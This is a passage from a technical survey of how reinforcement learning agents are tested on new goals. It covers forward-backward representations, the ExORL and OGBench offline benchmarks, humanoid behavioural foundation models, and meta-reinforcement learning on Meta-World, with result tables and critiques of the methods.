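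Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, propose learning the features and the policies together. Their *forward-backward (FB) representation* consists of two learned functions, F and B, each of which outputs a list of d numbers. F(s, a, z) describes the agent's future after it takes action a in state s, and B(s′) describes the ways of reaching state s′. The input z, also a list of d numbers, is the *task vector*. It selects one policy, π_z, from a family. In the notation of the 2023 paper, where rewards depend only on the state the agent enters, the functions should satisfy two conditions:

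M^π_z(s, a, s′) ≈ (F(s, a, z) · B(s′)) × ρ(s′)

π_z(s) = the action a that maximises F(s, a, z) · z

where ρ(s′) is the proportion of the training data in state s′. Given a new reward function r, the agent calculates

z_r = average of r(s) × B(s) over the training data

and follows the policy for that task vector. This calculation is a form of *task inference*, which means working out the task vector from a reward function or from samples of reward. It gives the best policy for the following reasons.

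1. Because Q = M r, the action values of any policy π_z are the sum over s′ of (F(s, a, z) · B(s′)) × ρ(s′) × r(s′).
2. F does not depend on s′, so it comes outside the sum. What remains is the average of r × B, which is z_r. The action values are therefore F(s, a, z) · z_r.
3. For the policy with z = z_r, these values are F(s, a, z_r) · z_r. By the second condition, the policy always takes the action that maximises this expression. A policy that always takes the best action by its own correct values is optimal.

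In the corridor, we can let B(s′) be a list of five numbers with a 1 in position s′ and 0 elsewhere. If the training data contain each cell equally often, the task vector is the list of rewards divided by five. The reward at the right end gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2), and the reward at the left end gives (0.2, 0, 0, 0, 0). The reward for entering cell 3, which the two features above could not represent, gives (0, 0, 0.2, 0, 0). The agent can also combine goals. To reach one state while avoiding another, it can use B for the first state minus a multiple of B for the second.

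A list with one number per state would be useless for a robot, so in practice the list's length, d, is much smaller and the agent can handle only some rewards exactly. A few numbers can still cover many goals. Touati and colleagues give the example of a ring of n positions, where two features, the sine and cosine of the position's angle, are enough to reach any position by the best route.

Training F and B requires no rewards. At each update, the learner draws a recorded transition, a random task vector and a second state unrelated to the transition. It adjusts F and B so that the predicted visits to the second state equal the immediate visit, if there is one, plus γ times the visits predicted from the next state. Touati and Ollivier prove that if, for every starting state and action, the remaining error in these predictions averages at most ε over the training data, the policy's loss is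 at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward.

The proof assumes that the training data cover the environment well, and FB does not solve the problem of collecting such data. Touati and Ollivier also acknowledge that an agent prepared for every reward may not perform best on any particular one.

### Old data with new rewards

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, studied how much the data matter. They worked with *offline datasets*, fixed records of past interaction from which an agent learns without acting. Earlier collections of such data mostly recorded an agent pursuing a task, and testers then scored other agents on the same task. The ExORL framework separates the two:

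1. An agent explores without any task reward, by default for 1 million steps. Yarats and colleagues used nine exploration methods: random actions and the eight methods from the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark.
2. The tester calculates the new reward for every recorded transition and adds it to the dataset.
3. A learning algorithm trains on the labelled data for 500,000 updates, without acting in the environment. The tester then scores the resulting policy.

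The third step in ExORL is training on the target task, so it tests whether data can be reused rather than whether a trained agent can. The score of an ordinary algorithm trained on the same data with the reward included also gives a natural upper reference point for agents that are not allowed to train on the new reward.

An offline learner can overestimate the value of actions that are missing from its data, because it cannot try them. Specialised algorithms guard against this by staying close to the recorded behaviour or by lowering the values of unfamiliar actions. On the ExORL datasets, however, TD3, a standard algorithm with no such protection, usually beat three specialised ones. Yarats and colleagues suggest that a learner has to guess less about untried actions when the data are diverse. Staying close to the recorded behaviour can also hurt performance when that behaviour does not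 suit the new task.

They then compared exploratory data with data from a simulated two-legged walker that was learning to stand. They trained TD3 on each dataset for four tasks: standing, walking, running and flipping. Its average score was 106% higher with the exploratory data. The standing agent's data were good for learning to stand but poor for the other tasks. With a mix of one quarter exploratory data and three quarters task data, TD3 did nearly as well on new tasks as with exploratory data alone.

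For a simulated robot arm, random actions gave better data than any of the eight exploration methods, which had driven the arm outside its workspace. Yarats and colleagues also tried rewarding an agent for both its task and exploration. The resulting data helped when the task changed from standing to walking but not when it changed from running forwards to running backwards, probably because the two kinds of running involve very different states.

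### Thirteen tasks without training

Touati and colleagues used three of the ExORL exploration methods' datasets to test agents that could not train on the new reward. They compared FB with ten versions of universal successor features, each with a different way of learning the features. The tests covered 13 tasks in four simulated environments:

- a maze, in which the agent had to reach 20 goals (counted as one task)
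- the two-legged walker, which had to stand, walk, run and flip
- a cheetah-like runner, which had to walk and run both forwards and backwards
- a four-legged robot, which had to stand, walk, run and jump

Each method first trained without rewards. In the maze, it then received the goal's position, and in the other environments it received 10,000 states labelled with rewards. It used this information to calculate a task vector of 100 numbers in the maze and 50 elsewhere. Touati and colleagues use "truly zero-shot" only when the agent receives the reward as an explicit function, and they call the use of reward samples few-shot without planning.

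The top-line was TD3, trained separately for each task on the same dataset with the rewards included. FB reached 81% of this top-line on average over all tasks and datasets. On the dataset from RND, one of the exploration methods, FB reached 85%. The next best method reached 74%, using *Laplacian* features, which change little from one state to the next but differ widely across the dataset. The other methods did well in some environments and badly in others, as these scores from the RND dataset show. The maximum score on each task is 1,000.

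| Way of obtaining features | Maze, reach goals | Walker, walk | Cheetah, run | Four-legged robot, stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 9 | 152 | 64 | 919 |
| Reconstructing the state | 4 | 457 | 68 | 770 |
| Predicting the next state | 8 | 607 | 66 | 973 |
| Laplacian features | 707 | 748 | 50 | 720 |
| FB | 710 | 760 | 247 | 815 |

The maze results show that a good description of the state can still be a poor set of features. The agent's x and y coordinates identify its position, so a network trained only to reconstruct or predict the state may learn little else. But a weighted sum of x and y always increases in one direction, so it can reward the agent for heading north-east but not for stopping at a chosen point. The four-legged robot, by contrast, could stand even with random features, so success on that task is little evidence that a method has learned good ones.

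A high percentage of the top-line may represent poor behaviour, because the top-line is low when the data are poor. This happened with the four-legged robot on the dataset from Proto, another exploration method, where TD3 itself did badly on every task. The features learned by predicting the next state scored 436 for standing on that dataset, compared with 973 on the RND dataset. Touati and colleagues acknowledge that the low top-line raised this method's overall percentage somewhat artificially.

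The 81% figure summarizes FB's performance better than the 85% figure, which comes from a single dataset. Touati and colleagues also tuned the methods' settings on the walker with that dataset, but they used the same settings for every method, so the comparison between methods is reasonably fair. The result is strong evidence that one pretrained agent can handle many hand-written rewards in small environments, though it performs moderately worse than agents trained separately for each reward. All four environments were deterministic, so it is less clear how well the methods would work where chance affects the next state.

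### A simulated humanoid

A humanoid body is much harder to control because it is unstable and an agent that explores without guidance rarely produces useful movement. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, addressed this by adding recordings of human motion. They describe the result as a *behavioural foundation model*, an agent pretrained without task rewards to hold many policies and select one for each new reward.

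Their method, FB-CPR, trains an FB representation while the agent acts in the simulator for 30 million steps. It also uses 8,902 motion recordings, about 29 hours, which show body positions but not the actions that would produce them. For each recording, the method averages B over the recorded states to get a task vector. A second network, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish the states in the recording from the states that the agent's policies visit. The method trains each policy both to maximise F · z and to visit states that the discriminator classifies as recorded. The second objective favours human-like movement without specifying a task.

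Tirinzoni and colleagues released the simulated environment as HumEnv. They test whether an agent can maximise one of 45 reward functions, for example for moving forwards or jumping, reach one of 50 poses, or follow a recorded motion. The recorded motions include 990 that were not in the training set. The top-lines come from algorithms that trained separately on each reward, pose or motion.

| Task and measure | Top-line | FB-CPR | Average share of top-line |
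|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards: average return | 249.7 | 151.7 | 61% |
| Poses: closeness over time | 0.98 | 0.68 | 69% |
| Poses: success rate | 0.98 | 0.48 | 48% |
| Unseen motions: success rate | 0.94 | 0.83 | 88% |

Tirinzoni and colleagues report an overall average of 73.4% of the top-line. Four of the seven measures in this average concern motion tracking, the kind of task that FB-CPR did best on and that most resembles its training. Giving the three kinds of task equal weight lowers the average to about 68%. The figure most relevant to changed rewards is 61%. It rose to 72% when Tirinzoni and colleagues replaced the network of 25 million parameters with a deeper one of 288 million, so the network's size and design accounted for part of the gap to the top-line.

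FB-CPR took about 12 seconds to process a new reward and complete a 300-step episode. A planner with access to the true simulator scored 18% higher but needed at least 30 minutes per episode.

The return may understate how useful FB-CPR's behaviour was. Tirinzoni and colleagues asked 50 people to compare video clips of FB-CPR and TD3 on the same tasks. On the reward tasks, the raters judged that the two succeeded about equally often, even though TD3 earned much more reward. They found FB-CPR more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. A reward for moving forwards does not specify how the body should move, and the motion recordings fill in some of what the reward leaves out. But the recordings also contain a lot of information about what people are likely to want, which makes the test a weaker measure of transfer to arbitrary rewards.

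The humanoid results also complicate the lesson from ExORL about data and algorithms. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained an offline version of FB on all 30 million transitions that an FB-CPR agent had collected, using the same number of updates, and it did substantially worse than the agent. For a body this complex, a large and varied dataset was not enough, and the training method mattered a great deal.

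FB-CPR struggles with behaviour very different from the recordings, such as movement on the ground. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) breaks down the scores on the 45 reward functions, eight of which are for crawling. FB-CPR beat plain FB on all eight, in one case by 192 to 26, but scored below 25 on four of them. The agent also senses only its own body, so it cannot do tasks that involve handling objects or finding its way around.

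### Physical robots

Researchers have begun to use FB on physical robots. BFM-Zero, a 2025 system, applied a method based on FB-CPR to a humanoid, again using motion recordings. Large collections of such recordings are not readily available for four-legged robots, so in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026) trained one in simulation without any recordings.

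Hu and colleagues first had the agent explore with random task vectors, but it collected data with little variety and learned to drag its feet. An extra training term that encouraged natural movement reduced the dragging but made exploration and performance worse, perhaps because the term favoured standing still. They then had the agent choose exploration goals from the states it had visited least often. In simulation, this led to better performance on new rewards than other ways of exploring, and the resulting policies ran on the physical robot without further training.

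Success on the robot also depends on how well the policies tolerate errors in the simulator, so only the simulated tests isolate the effect of changing the reward.

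## Tests that name a situation to be reached

A tester can also set a new goal without a reward function by giving the agent a state to reach, such as a position in a maze or an arrangement of blocks on a table. An agent with a goal-conditioned policy can act on such a goal immediately.

When a test names a situation to be reached, nobody needs to write a reward by hand, because the agent earns 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. A success rate of 60% is also easier to interpret than a return, which means little without a top score to compare it with. And any recorded state can serve as a goal, so an offline dataset without rewards contains a huge number of practice tasks. In *OGBench*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) compare this to the way language models learn from unlabelled text.

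Many goals are not single states, which Touati and colleagues also raised as an objection to these tests. For example, "run fast while staying upright" describes a way of moving. A tester could name a state in which the robot is upright and moving fast, but the robot might reach that state for an instant and then fall over.

One reply is that many useful jobs do end in a definite state, such as a closed drawer or a delivered parcel. Another is that an agent able to get from any state to any other must have learned a lot about its environment, which further training could adapt to other rewards. Park and colleagues take roughly this view and see goal-reaching as a promising form of general pretraining. But this is a better argument for training agents to reach goals than for testing them only on goals, because a high success rate in a maze is weak evidence of how well the agent would do at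 a task such as running.

### Learning about many goals from one path

An ordinary action value, Q(s, a), has one goal built into it. A *universal value function*, which Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced in 2015, takes the goal as an extra input, so Q(s, a, g) is the action value for an agent heading for goal g. In the corridor, Q(3, right, 5) and Q(3, left, 1) are both 0.9. When the goal moves from cell 5 to cell 1, only the input g changes. A single network can learn the values for all the goals it trains on and may also give reasonable estimates for others.

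Training such a network is difficult if the agent rarely reaches the goals it is given, because nearly all its rewards are then 0. *Hindsight relabelling*, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the intended goal with a state that the agent did reach. Suppose the agent starts in cell 3 with cell 1 as its goal, but moves right twice and ends in cell 5. As an attempt to reach cell 1, the episode earned nothing. Relabelling turns it into three successful examples:

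| Goal after relabelling | Move | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 4 | Right from cell 3 | 1 |
| Cell 5 | Right from cell 4 | 1 |
| Cell 5 | Right from cell 3 | 0.9 |

This works because the moves would have had the same results whatever the goal was. It is less reliable where chance affects the next state, since the agent may have reached the new goal by luck.

Relabelling within a path also has a limit, because it pairs each state only with states that came later on the same path. Suppose a dataset contains one path from cell 2 to cell 3 and another from cell 3 through cell 4 to cell 5. Neither path goes from cell 2 to cell 5. *Stitching* means combining parts of separate recorded paths into a route that nobody recorded. The agent can do this with the Bellman equation if it also considers cell 5 as a goal when learning from the first path:

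Q(2, right, 5) = 0 + γ × (highest value in cell 3 for goal 5) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

Stitching is useful even when all the data come from an expert. Each recorded path is already the shortest way to its own end point, but none shows how to head for cell 5 from cell 2. An agent that only imitates recorded actions must therefore rely on its network to generalise.

### The environments and data in OGBench

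OGBench is a widely used benchmark for learning to reach goals from offline data. It has 8 types of environment, 85 datasets and implementations of 6 algorithms.

| Environment | Task | Steps needed for the longest task (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | Move a point through a maze | 600 |
| AntMaze | Walk a four-legged robot through a maze | 1,000 |
| HumanoidMaze | Walk a humanoid through a maze | 3,000 |
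| AntSoccer | Dribble a ball with the four-legged robot | 1,000 |
| Cube | Arrange one to four blocks with a robot arm | 400 |
| Scene | Arrange a block, a drawer and a window, using buttons that lock and unlock the last two | 400 |
| Puzzle | Press buttons that switch their own colour and their neighbours' | 800 |
| Powderworld | Draw a picture with materials such as sand, water and fire | 100 |

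The dynamics are the same in training and testing, so OGBench isolates the change of goal better than most of the suites described earlier. Some of its goals also require combinations that the agent has probably never seen. The largest puzzle has 24 buttons, which gives 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible colour patterns, while its standard dataset contains only 5 million transitions. However, OGBench does not test whether an agent can recognise entirely new objects.

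Park and colleagues generated the data with scripted or trained policies so that they could control what each dataset contains. There are five types:

- *Navigate* data come from a slightly noisy expert that repeatedly travels to random goals. These are the standard data for the mazes and for AntSoccer.
- *Stitch* data contain only short paths. In the mazes, each covers at most four cells, and the agent may have to combine up to eight of them.
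- *Explore* data come from a walker that changes direction at random every ten steps. They cover the maze well but contain little purposeful behaviour, so they test whether an agent can learn from poor examples.
- *Play* data come from scripts that handle objects, press buttons or draw at random. They test whether an agent can turn aimless activity into an ordered sequence.
- *Noisy* data cover the same robot-arm tasks as play data, but with larger random errors in the actions and so a wider range of states.

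A researcher can compare scores in the same maze on navigate and stitch data to see how well a method stitches. To isolate the effect of chance, another maze is the same size as the "large" maze but contains black holes that send the agent to one of three exits at random, one of which is a dead end. Many tasks come in two versions, one with exact measurements as input and one with small camera images.

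The six algorithms represent different ways of using the data:

| Method | How it learns |
|---|---|
| GCBC | Imitates the recorded actions that came before each goal |
| GCIVL | Learns the value of each state for each goal and favours actions that led to higher values |
| GCIQL | Learns the values of actions as well as states |
| QRL | Learns distances between states, using the rule that a detour cannot be shorter than the best direct route |
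| CRL | Learns to distinguish states that followed an action from unrelated states |
| HIQL | Trains one policy to choose a nearby subgoal and another to reach it |

### How OGBench scores an agent

The usual procedure is as follows.

1. The agent trains on one dataset for 1 million updates, or 500,000 if its input is images.
2. The tester uses five fixed pairs of starting state and goal, with slight random variation between episodes.
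3. The agent attempts each pair 50 times. An episode ends as soon as the agent reaches the goal.
4. The tester does this at each of the last three checkpoints, which are 100,000 updates apart, and averages the success rates. This makes 750 attempts per trained agent.
5. The tester averages the results over eight random seeds, or four for images.

In OGBench, the agent receives a complete state as its goal, but only part of that state counts towards success. In AntMaze, the robot must reach the right place but need not match the goal's joint angles. In the robot-arm tasks, only the objects matter. The agent has to work out which details of the goal are important, or waste effort on matching all of them. OGBench also has versions that give the agent only the relevant details, which can help a researcher check whether the irrelevant ones are causing a low score.

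Park and colleagues argue strongly for testing agents on several goals. Earlier researchers often trained an agent to reach any goal and then tested it on just one. In an older version of the large AntMaze with a single test goal, GCIQL scored 64% and 55% on two datasets, while QRL scored 37% and 38%. With OGBench's five goals and navigate data, GCIQL scored 34% and QRL 75%. The datasets changed along with the goals, so the number of goals may not fully explain why the ranking reversed.

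OGBench's main results include no top-line, so a low score could mean that the method is weak or that the data are inadequate. Park and colleagues tried to rule out inadequate data by using easier versions of each hard task to estimate how much data the hard task needs. OGBench also has 410 single-goal tasks, on which an ordinary algorithm can train with the reward for one goal. Scores on these tasks would make a natural top-line.

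### Why the rankings change between tasks

The following success rates, in per cent, come from the original OGBench experiments. All are for agents that receive exact measurements.

| Task and data | GCBC | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, large, navigate | 29 | 45 | 34 | 86 | 39 | 58 |
| AntMaze, large, navigate | 24 | 16 | 34 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
| AntMaze, large, stitch | 3 | 18 | 7 | 18 | 11 | 67 |
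| AntMaze, large, explore | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| AntMaze, teleport, navigate | 26 | 39 | 35 | 35 | 53 | 42 |
| HumanoidMaze, large, navigate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 24 | 49 |
| Cube, one block, play | 6 | 53 | 68 | 5 | 19 | 15 |
| Scene, play | 5 | 42 | 51 | 5 | 19 | 38 |
| Puzzle, 3 × 3, play | 2 | 6 | 95 | 1 | 3 | 12 |

HIQL was the strongest method overall, but GCIQL beat it easily on the smaller puzzle. Several differences between the tasks help explain such reversals.

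Some tests require stitching, which means combining parts of different recorded paths to reach a goal. CRL estimates how likely the recorded behaviour was to reach a goal, whereas HIQL estimates how quickly the best behaviour could reach it. If no recorded path connects two places, CRL is unlikely to rate the route between them highly. In the large AntMaze, CRL's score fell from 83% on navigate data to 11% on stitch data, while HIQL's fell from 91% to 67%. With images as input, CRL scored 84% to HIQL's 53% on navigate data, but 11% to HIQL's 28% on stitch data.

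Chance also affects scores. HIQL and QRL learn the values of states but not of individual actions, so they can mistake a lucky result for the reliable effect of an action. In PointMaze, QRL's score fell from 86% in the large maze to 4% in the maze with black holes. GCIVL has the same weakness, but its score in AntMaze rose from 16% to 39% between the same two mazes. The black holes may have helped it by occasionally dropping it near the goal. Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that HIQL relied on such luck when trained on stitch data, and that luck alone gave it a success rate of about 33%. Scores near one third in the maze with black holes are therefore poor evidence of skill.

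Long distances favour methods that break the journey into stages, which probably explains much of HIQL's advantage in the HumanoidMaze. Park and colleagues suspect that its two specialised policies also help it to generalise. On the 3 × 3 puzzle, the better method depended on the form of the input. GCIQL scored 95% to HIQL's 12% with exact measurements, but 1% to HIQL's 73% with images. HIQL's representation of subgoals receives an extra training signal with images, which may explain part of its improvement.

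The data can matter as much as the method. When Park and colleagues removed all random error from the expert's actions, the success rate on the task with one block fell from 99% to 6%. A perfect expert visits few states, so an agent that makes a small mistake soon reaches states the data do not cover. This agrees with the ExORL result that varied data help an agent learn new tasks.

Park and colleagues do not know why CRL beats GCIQL at walking but loses to it at handling objects, or why some methods do worse at steering a point through a maze than at steering a four-legged robot through one. They also found that policies usually did better when trained only on goals from later in the same path, even in Scene and Puzzle, which require stitching. The policies must then be stitching partly through the network's generalisation, which is hard to predict or control.

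### Thirteen methods compared in 2026

Jeon and Lee compared 13 methods on ten OGBench tasks with exact measurements as input in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (September 2026). They used four seeds and 15 attempts per goal, so their scores are less precise than the original ones. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for six of the methods on seven of the tasks.

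| Task | BC | FBC | GCIQL | CRL | TRL | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, large | 25 | 71 | 34 | 33 | 33 | 50 |
| AntMaze, large | 22 | 22 | 37 | 85 | 46 | 60 |
| HumanoidMaze, large | 2 | 1 | 5 | 28 | 8 | 22 |
| AntSoccer, open arena | 3 | 17 | 77 | 35 | 73 | 73 |
| Cube, two blocks | 1 | 4 | 64 | 35 | 30 | 54 |
| Scene | 4 | 23 | 61 | 26 | 77 | 87 |
| Puzzle, 4 × 4 | 0 | 1 | 28 | 0 | 34 | 73 |

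BC and FBC both imitate recorded actions. FBC uses a more flexible policy that can represent several quite different actions for the same situation, whereas BC tends to blend them. Although neither method learns values, FBC had the best PointMaze score of all 13 methods, so part of the difficulty in PointMaze may be representing the choices at a junction. FBC did no better than BC in AntMaze.

DCRL, which Jeon and Lee propose, had the highest average over the ten tasks, at 68%. TRL, a related method, came second with about 55%. But DCRL had the top score on only two tasks, Scene and the 4 × 4 puzzle. It did well on average mainly because it avoided the very low scores that every other method had on at least one task.

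A method's scores can also vary widely among the five goals, which the averages don't show. In the large HumanoidMaze, where ten of the 13 methods scored below 10%, DCRL averaged 22%, but it scored 39% and 66% on two goals and 5% or less on the other three. In PointMaze, FBC's scores ranged from 17% to 98%. With only five goals, replacing one could change a method's average by several points and perhaps its rank.

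A method's score can also depend on its implementation. QRL scored 7% in the large PointMaze, compared with 86% in the original experiments. The four other methods in both sets of results scored within six points of their original figures, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers implemented or tuned QRL.

### Building long routes from short ones

DCRL addresses a weakness in learning values for distant goals. Jeon and Lee define the value of a goal d steps away as γ^d. An ordinary method estimates this value from its estimate one or a few steps later, which in turn depends on still later estimates. An error near the goal can therefore pass through many updates before it reaches the start.

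DCRL instead splits a recorded path at its midpoint, w, and multiplies the values of the halves:

V(s, g) = V(s, w) × V(w, g)

It keeps halving the path until each piece is a single step, then learns the values from the shortest pieces upwards. With γ = 0.9, a single step is worth 0.9, two steps are worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, four are worth 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.66 and eight are worth 0.43. Getting from one step to eight takes three rounds of multiplication, and getting to 1,024 would take ten. The training also looks for shorter routes by joining different paths.

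In the giant HumanoidMaze, DCRL's success rate fell from 93% to 18% when it learned the long pieces before the short ones. Removing the part that stitches paths together lowered its average over the ten standard tasks from 68% to 45%.

Jeon and Lee also ran five harder tasks with datasets of up to a billion transitions. DCRL averaged 64%, and SHARSA, a method that uses subgoals, averaged 55%. But SHARSA did better than DCRL with four blocks (74% to 37%) and with eight (15% to 5%). Every other method scored 0 on the eight-block task. The block tasks take fewer steps than the giant maze, so distance alone cannot explain their difficulty. In all five tasks, the agent received only the relevant part of the goal, such as a position in the maze, which also makes the scores hard to compare with the original ones.

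### Avoiding routes that depend on luck

DCRL assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, because multiplying average values generally gives the wrong answer when they are random. In October 2026, Bae and colleagues introduced BGP, a method for random dynamics. It looks for places in the data where the agent's future is hard to predict, such as the entrance to a black hole, and uses them as landmarks on a map. When the agent receives a goal, BGP searches the map for a route. It judges each landmark by all the places recorded paths went from it, so it can rule out a black hole if one of the exits leads to a dead end.

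In the AntMaze with black holes, BGP reached 90% on navigate data, compared with 42% for HIQL, which BGP uses to travel between landmarks. In the ordinary large maze, BGP scored 90% and HIQL 91%. A map alone is not enough to handle the black holes. GAS, which also plans on a map, scored 94% on explore data in the large maze but only 39% on navigate data with the black holes. When Bae and colleagues kept BGP's map but ignored the possible outcomes beyond each landmark, BGP's average on the navigate and stitch data for the black-hole maze fell from 91% to 44%.

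The comparison slightly favours BGP, because Bae and colleagues chose some of its settings separately for each dataset and reported the best configuration. BGP also searches for a route after it receives the goal. That planning would disqualify it as a zero-shot method under Di Ventura and colleagues' definition, even though it never trains on the new goal.

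## Tests that leave the agent to discover the goal

A tester who names a state or supplies a reward function gives the agent the new goal in a form it can read. Outside the laboratory, often nobody does this. A household robot with a new owner won't receive a reward function for tidying the kitchen, and may have to learn where the cups belong from the owner's reactions. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* lists three situations that don't suit a goal-conditioned policy: the agent doesn't know the goal, there is no good way to encode it, or the encoding is too unlike those in training for the policy to interpret. If agents will face such situations, a test should require them to work out the goal. The same reasoning supports testing agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions.

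In these tests, the agent is not given a description of the goal, but it still receives a numerical reward for what it does. A household robot's owner would have to score its work to provide that reward, so the tests cover only part of the household problem.

### Several attempts at one hidden task

Most of these tests come from *meta-reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns a new one quickly from its own experience.

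1. The designer chooses a distribution of tasks, such as running at different speeds, and splits it into training tasks and test tasks.
2. During training, the agent receives one task at a time without a description and attempts it for several episodes. The environment resets after each episode, but the task stays the same. Training adjusts the agent to earn more reward over the whole series.
3. During testing, the agent receives a new task, again without a description. It can learn about the task only from the states and rewards that follow its own actions.
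4. The tester records a score for each episode. A rise from the first episode to the last shows that the agent is learning about the task.

Suppose the reward in the corridor may be at either end and the agent has five episodes. The best plan is to try one end in the first episode and, if there is no reward, go to the other end from then on. This plan scores an average of 0.5 in the first episode and 1 in each of the other four. An agent that retains nothing between episodes averages 0.5 in every episode, which is the limit that Irpan and Song's argument implies for a policy that sees only the cell number. An agent that is given the goal scores 1 in every episode.

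The agent learns to explore because the training objective covers the whole series. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, the objective is

expected sum, over episodes j = 1 to H and steps t = 0 to T − 1, of γ^((j − 1)T + t) × reward

where H is the number of episodes and T is the number of steps in each. The exponent counts steps from the start of the first episode, so discounting continues across resets. A first episode that earns nothing can still be worthwhile if it shows the agent where to find the reward later.

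### Adapting by gradient steps or through memory

McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, describe two well-known methods on which many others build. *MAML*, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, looks for starting weights from which ordinary training works quickly. In its simplest form, the agent practises a task with its starting weights θ and then takes one gradient step:

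θ′ = θ + α × (gradient of the task score at θ)

where α is the step size. MAML chooses θ to maximise the average score of θ′ over the training tasks. In other words, it judges the starting weights by how well the agent does after practice.

In the corridor, the probability p of reaching the right end affects how fast the agent learns, but not a policy's average score over the two tasks. With p = 0.99, the agent visits the left end about once in a hundred episodes and would take a long time to find a reward there. With p = 0.5, it soon finds the reward at either end, so p = 0.5 is the best starting point for MAML.

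*RL²* trains a recurrent network's weights slowly, then keeps them fixed during the test, when the network can learn quickly through its memory. At each step, the network receives the current state, the previous action and the reward that followed. It combines them with its memory, a list of numbers carried over from step to step and from episode to episode. In the corridor, the network can record that the right end had no reward and go left in the next episode.

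An RL² agent can change its behaviour in the middle of an episode, while MAML usually collects several episodes before each gradient step. But gradient steps can keep improving an agent on an unfamiliar task, while RL²'s memory may be of little use in situations that training did not prepare it for. Researchers disagree about whether either method is better than ordinary fine-tuning.

### A hidden running speed

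A common test uses HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and hides its target speed from the agent. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the target speed lies anywhere between 0 and 2, and the agent attempts each test task for 25 episodes of 100 steps each.

In a simplified version, the reward at each step is the negative of the gap between the agent's speed and the target speed. If the agent runs at speed 1 and receives −0.6, the target must be 0.4 or 1.6. If it then speeds up to 1.2 and receives −0.4, the target is 1.6. Two measurements are enough, so a good agent can find the goal early in the first episode.

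Najar and colleagues found that their agent earned high returns from the first episode and stayed at that level. The agent may have found the target speed almost at once, but the flat curve alone does not prove it, because an agent that always ran at speed 1 would also have a flat curve and would miss the target by only 0.5 on average. *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2022) provides more direct evidence about a different agent. That agent's memory contents for different target speeds fell into roughly separate regions, so its memory held information about the goal.

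Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) argued in *Meta-World* that such tests are too narrow, because experience of running at many speeds is unlikely to help an agent learn quickly to open a door. They designed Meta-World, the suite of robot-arm tasks that Continual World also draws on, partly to test how well agents adapt to more varied tasks.

### Three sets of tasks in Meta-World

Meta-World has 50 families of tasks, such as pushing an object or opening a drawer. Within each family, the positions of the object and the goal vary. The suite includes three sets for meta-reinforcement learning.

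| Set | Training tasks | Test tasks | What the agent must discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML1 | One family, with 50 arrangements of object and goal | The same family, with new arrangements | Where the goal is |
| ML10 | 10 families | 5 other families | What kind of task it faces and how to do it |
| ML45 | 45 families | 5 other families | What kind of task it faces and how to do it |

Yu and colleagues tested ML1 on 50 new arrangements, but the suite's current documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions*, gives 10. An agent typically succeeds if it brings the object within a few centimetres of the goal.

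ML1 hides the goal's position, so the agent must find it by trial and error. ML10 and ML45 hide the task family instead. For example, *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2024) describes a test in which an agent that learned to close a drawer must open one.

Researchers differ on whether the agent should see the goal's coordinates in ML10 and ML45. Najar and colleagues include them and call this the standard convention, but McLean and colleagues describe agents in meta-reinforcement learning as unable to see the goal's location. An agent that sees the coordinates knows where the goal is but not what to do there. In Najar and colleagues' version, the coordinates may change between episodes, so remembering an earlier position would not help.

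Yu and colleagues reported the success rates below, in per cent. PEARL, the third method, estimates a summary of the task from the agent's experience and gives it to the policy.

| Method | ML10, training families | ML10, test families | ML45, training families | ML45, test families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4 | 31.6 | 40.7 | 39.9 |
| RL² | 86.9 | 35.8 | 70.0 | 33.3 |
| PEARL | 23.2 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 22.0 |

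RL² had learned most of the ten training families in ML10, but its success rate fell by about 51 percentage points on new ones. These figures average the highest success rates that each method reached, so they somewhat overstate typical performance. Each test family accounts for 20 points of the average, so one easy family can make a large difference. With the current reward functions, which differ from the originals, McLean and colleagues later found no statistically significant difference between MAML and RL² after ten episodes of adaptation.

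### METTA and its rivals

METTA, which Najar and colleagues introduced in October 2026, combines features of both approaches. Its memory within an episode is a small neural network that takes a gradient step each time new information arrives. These steps reduce the error in predicting one transformed version of the input from another, rather than directly maximising reward. At the end of each episode, METTA stores a summary, and in later episodes it retrieves the summaries that seem relevant. The rest of METTA's network stays fixed during the test.

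On the unseen families in both ML10 and ML45, METTA succeeded more than 50% of the time. It beat the baselines, which included RL², MAML and several transformer-based methods, by up to about 40 percentage points. But Najar and colleagues gave every method the same limited amount of training and used the baselines' default settings. If METTA scored only slightly above 50%, a baseline 40 points behind would have scored little more than 10%, well below what MAML and RL² reached in 2019. The set-ups differ, but this suggests that longer training or better tuning might reduce the gap.

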